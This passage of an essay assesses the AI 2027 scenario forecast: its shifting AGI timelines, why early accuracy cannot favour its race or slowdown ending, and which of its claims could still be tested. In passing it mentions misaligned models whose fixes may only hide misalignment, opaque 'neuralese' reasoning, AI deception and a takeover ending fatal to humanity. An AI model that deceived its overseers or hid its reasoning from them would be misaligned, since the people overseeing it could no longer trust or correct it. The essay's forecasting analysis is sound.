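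The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier still. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo's August median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was November 2028, and his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. So during the same year, his most likely date became later while his medians became earlier, which is possible because the mode and the median measure different things.

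A median that moves by more than a year in a few months is a poor basis for a government's schedule, even though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while some of the group's earlier ones may have allowed for a slowdown. If governments or companies do slow down, as OpenAI briefly did in 2026, a late arrival won't show that the August forecasts were wrong.

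### Why the dates matter to the endings

The committee in *AI 2027* votes in October 2027, 30 months after the story begins. At the 65% pace estimated in the February grading, the vote would fall in February 2029, just after a new American president takes office. At the 70–90% pace estimated in the August grading, it would fall between January and November 2028, while Trump is still president. This small change in the grade affects which administration would face the choice, and whether the choice would come before or after the election that Plan A depends on.

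The size of the lead matters as much as the date. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the top American companies were within about two months of one another, which supports Max Harms's doubt that any of them would have a comfortable lead. The vote would then have to bind several companies to have much effect. But if no theft occurs and China stays four to seven months behind, the United States would have more time to spend on safety than it does in the story. There, DeepCent is only two months behind at the vote, partly because spies stole Agent-2.

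The time between full coding automation and superintelligence determines how long anyone has to react. In February, Kokotajlo expected it to be about a year, and Lifland about two. Much of the difference comes from their estimates of how fast AI systems improve at *research taste*, or judging which experiments are worth running. Lifland reports on the AI Futures Project's blog that putting his estimate into Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the period from 1 year to 1.75, and the added nine months are three times as long as OpenBrain takes to build Safer-2.

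### What a good score can't show

A good record up to the vote wouldn't help a reader choose between the endings. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{race ending} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{slowdown ending} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{race ending})}{P(\text{slowdown ending})} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{race ending})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{slowdown ending})}$$

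Both endings have the same opening, so the accuracy of the story's claims about that opening doesn't favor either ending. Someone who thought the race ending was three times as likely as the other before checking the revenue figures should still think so afterwards.

Success so far is also weak evidence that the second half of the story will be accurate. The AI Futures Project got its figures for 2025 and 2026 mainly by extending existing trends. For 2027 it had to guess how AI would change the speed of AI research, and it considered progress up to five times slower or faster plausible.

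The step from misaligned system to extinction is even harder to grade. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment pointed out that revenue and benchmark scores are easy to check, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Nor could anyone see what would have happened if a real committee had voted the other way. If it voted to slow down and people survived, supporters could say the vote had saved everyone, and critics could say there had been no danger. If the race ending came true, no human would be left to record that the forecast was right.

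### What could still be tested

By the end of 2026, *AI 2027* has a leading company worth $2.5 trillion, an American stock market up 30% over the year, and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington. These predictions are easy to check but barely affect the endings. Time horizons are more informative, but the target depends on which of the group's models is used. An *AI 2027* pace implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year under the old model and about a year under the newer one. A two-month horizon would exceed the first target but fall short of the second, so the group should choose a model before the result is known. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone will be able to tell by the end of 2026 whether the rapid acceleration will begin in 2027.

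Several later claims bear directly on the endings, including the theft of Agent-2 and the switch from readable reasoning to neuralese, both set in early 2027. Once coding is fully automated, it will be possible to see whether research as a whole speeds up as sharply as in the story, or whether experiments hold it back. Researchers could already test part of the race ending by deliberately training a misaligned model, applying a quick fix like OpenBrain's, and checking whether the fix removes the misalignment or only hides it. A more capable system might still behave differently.

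Other forecasters show how to make such tests fairer. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which leaves less room for hindsight. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. *AI 2027* gives no such probabilities for its individual claims, so readers can't tell from its hits and misses whether those claims were overconfident.

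The dated steps in *AI 2027* make it easier to test than a forecast that gives only a date for AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and criticizes the company for making no intermediate predictions that would reveal an error sooner. The endings of *AI 2027* need intermediate predictions too. Forecasters could, for example, estimate now how likely a company is to stop using its best model for a month because of circumstantial evidence of deception, and how likely its closest rival is to continue without a pause.
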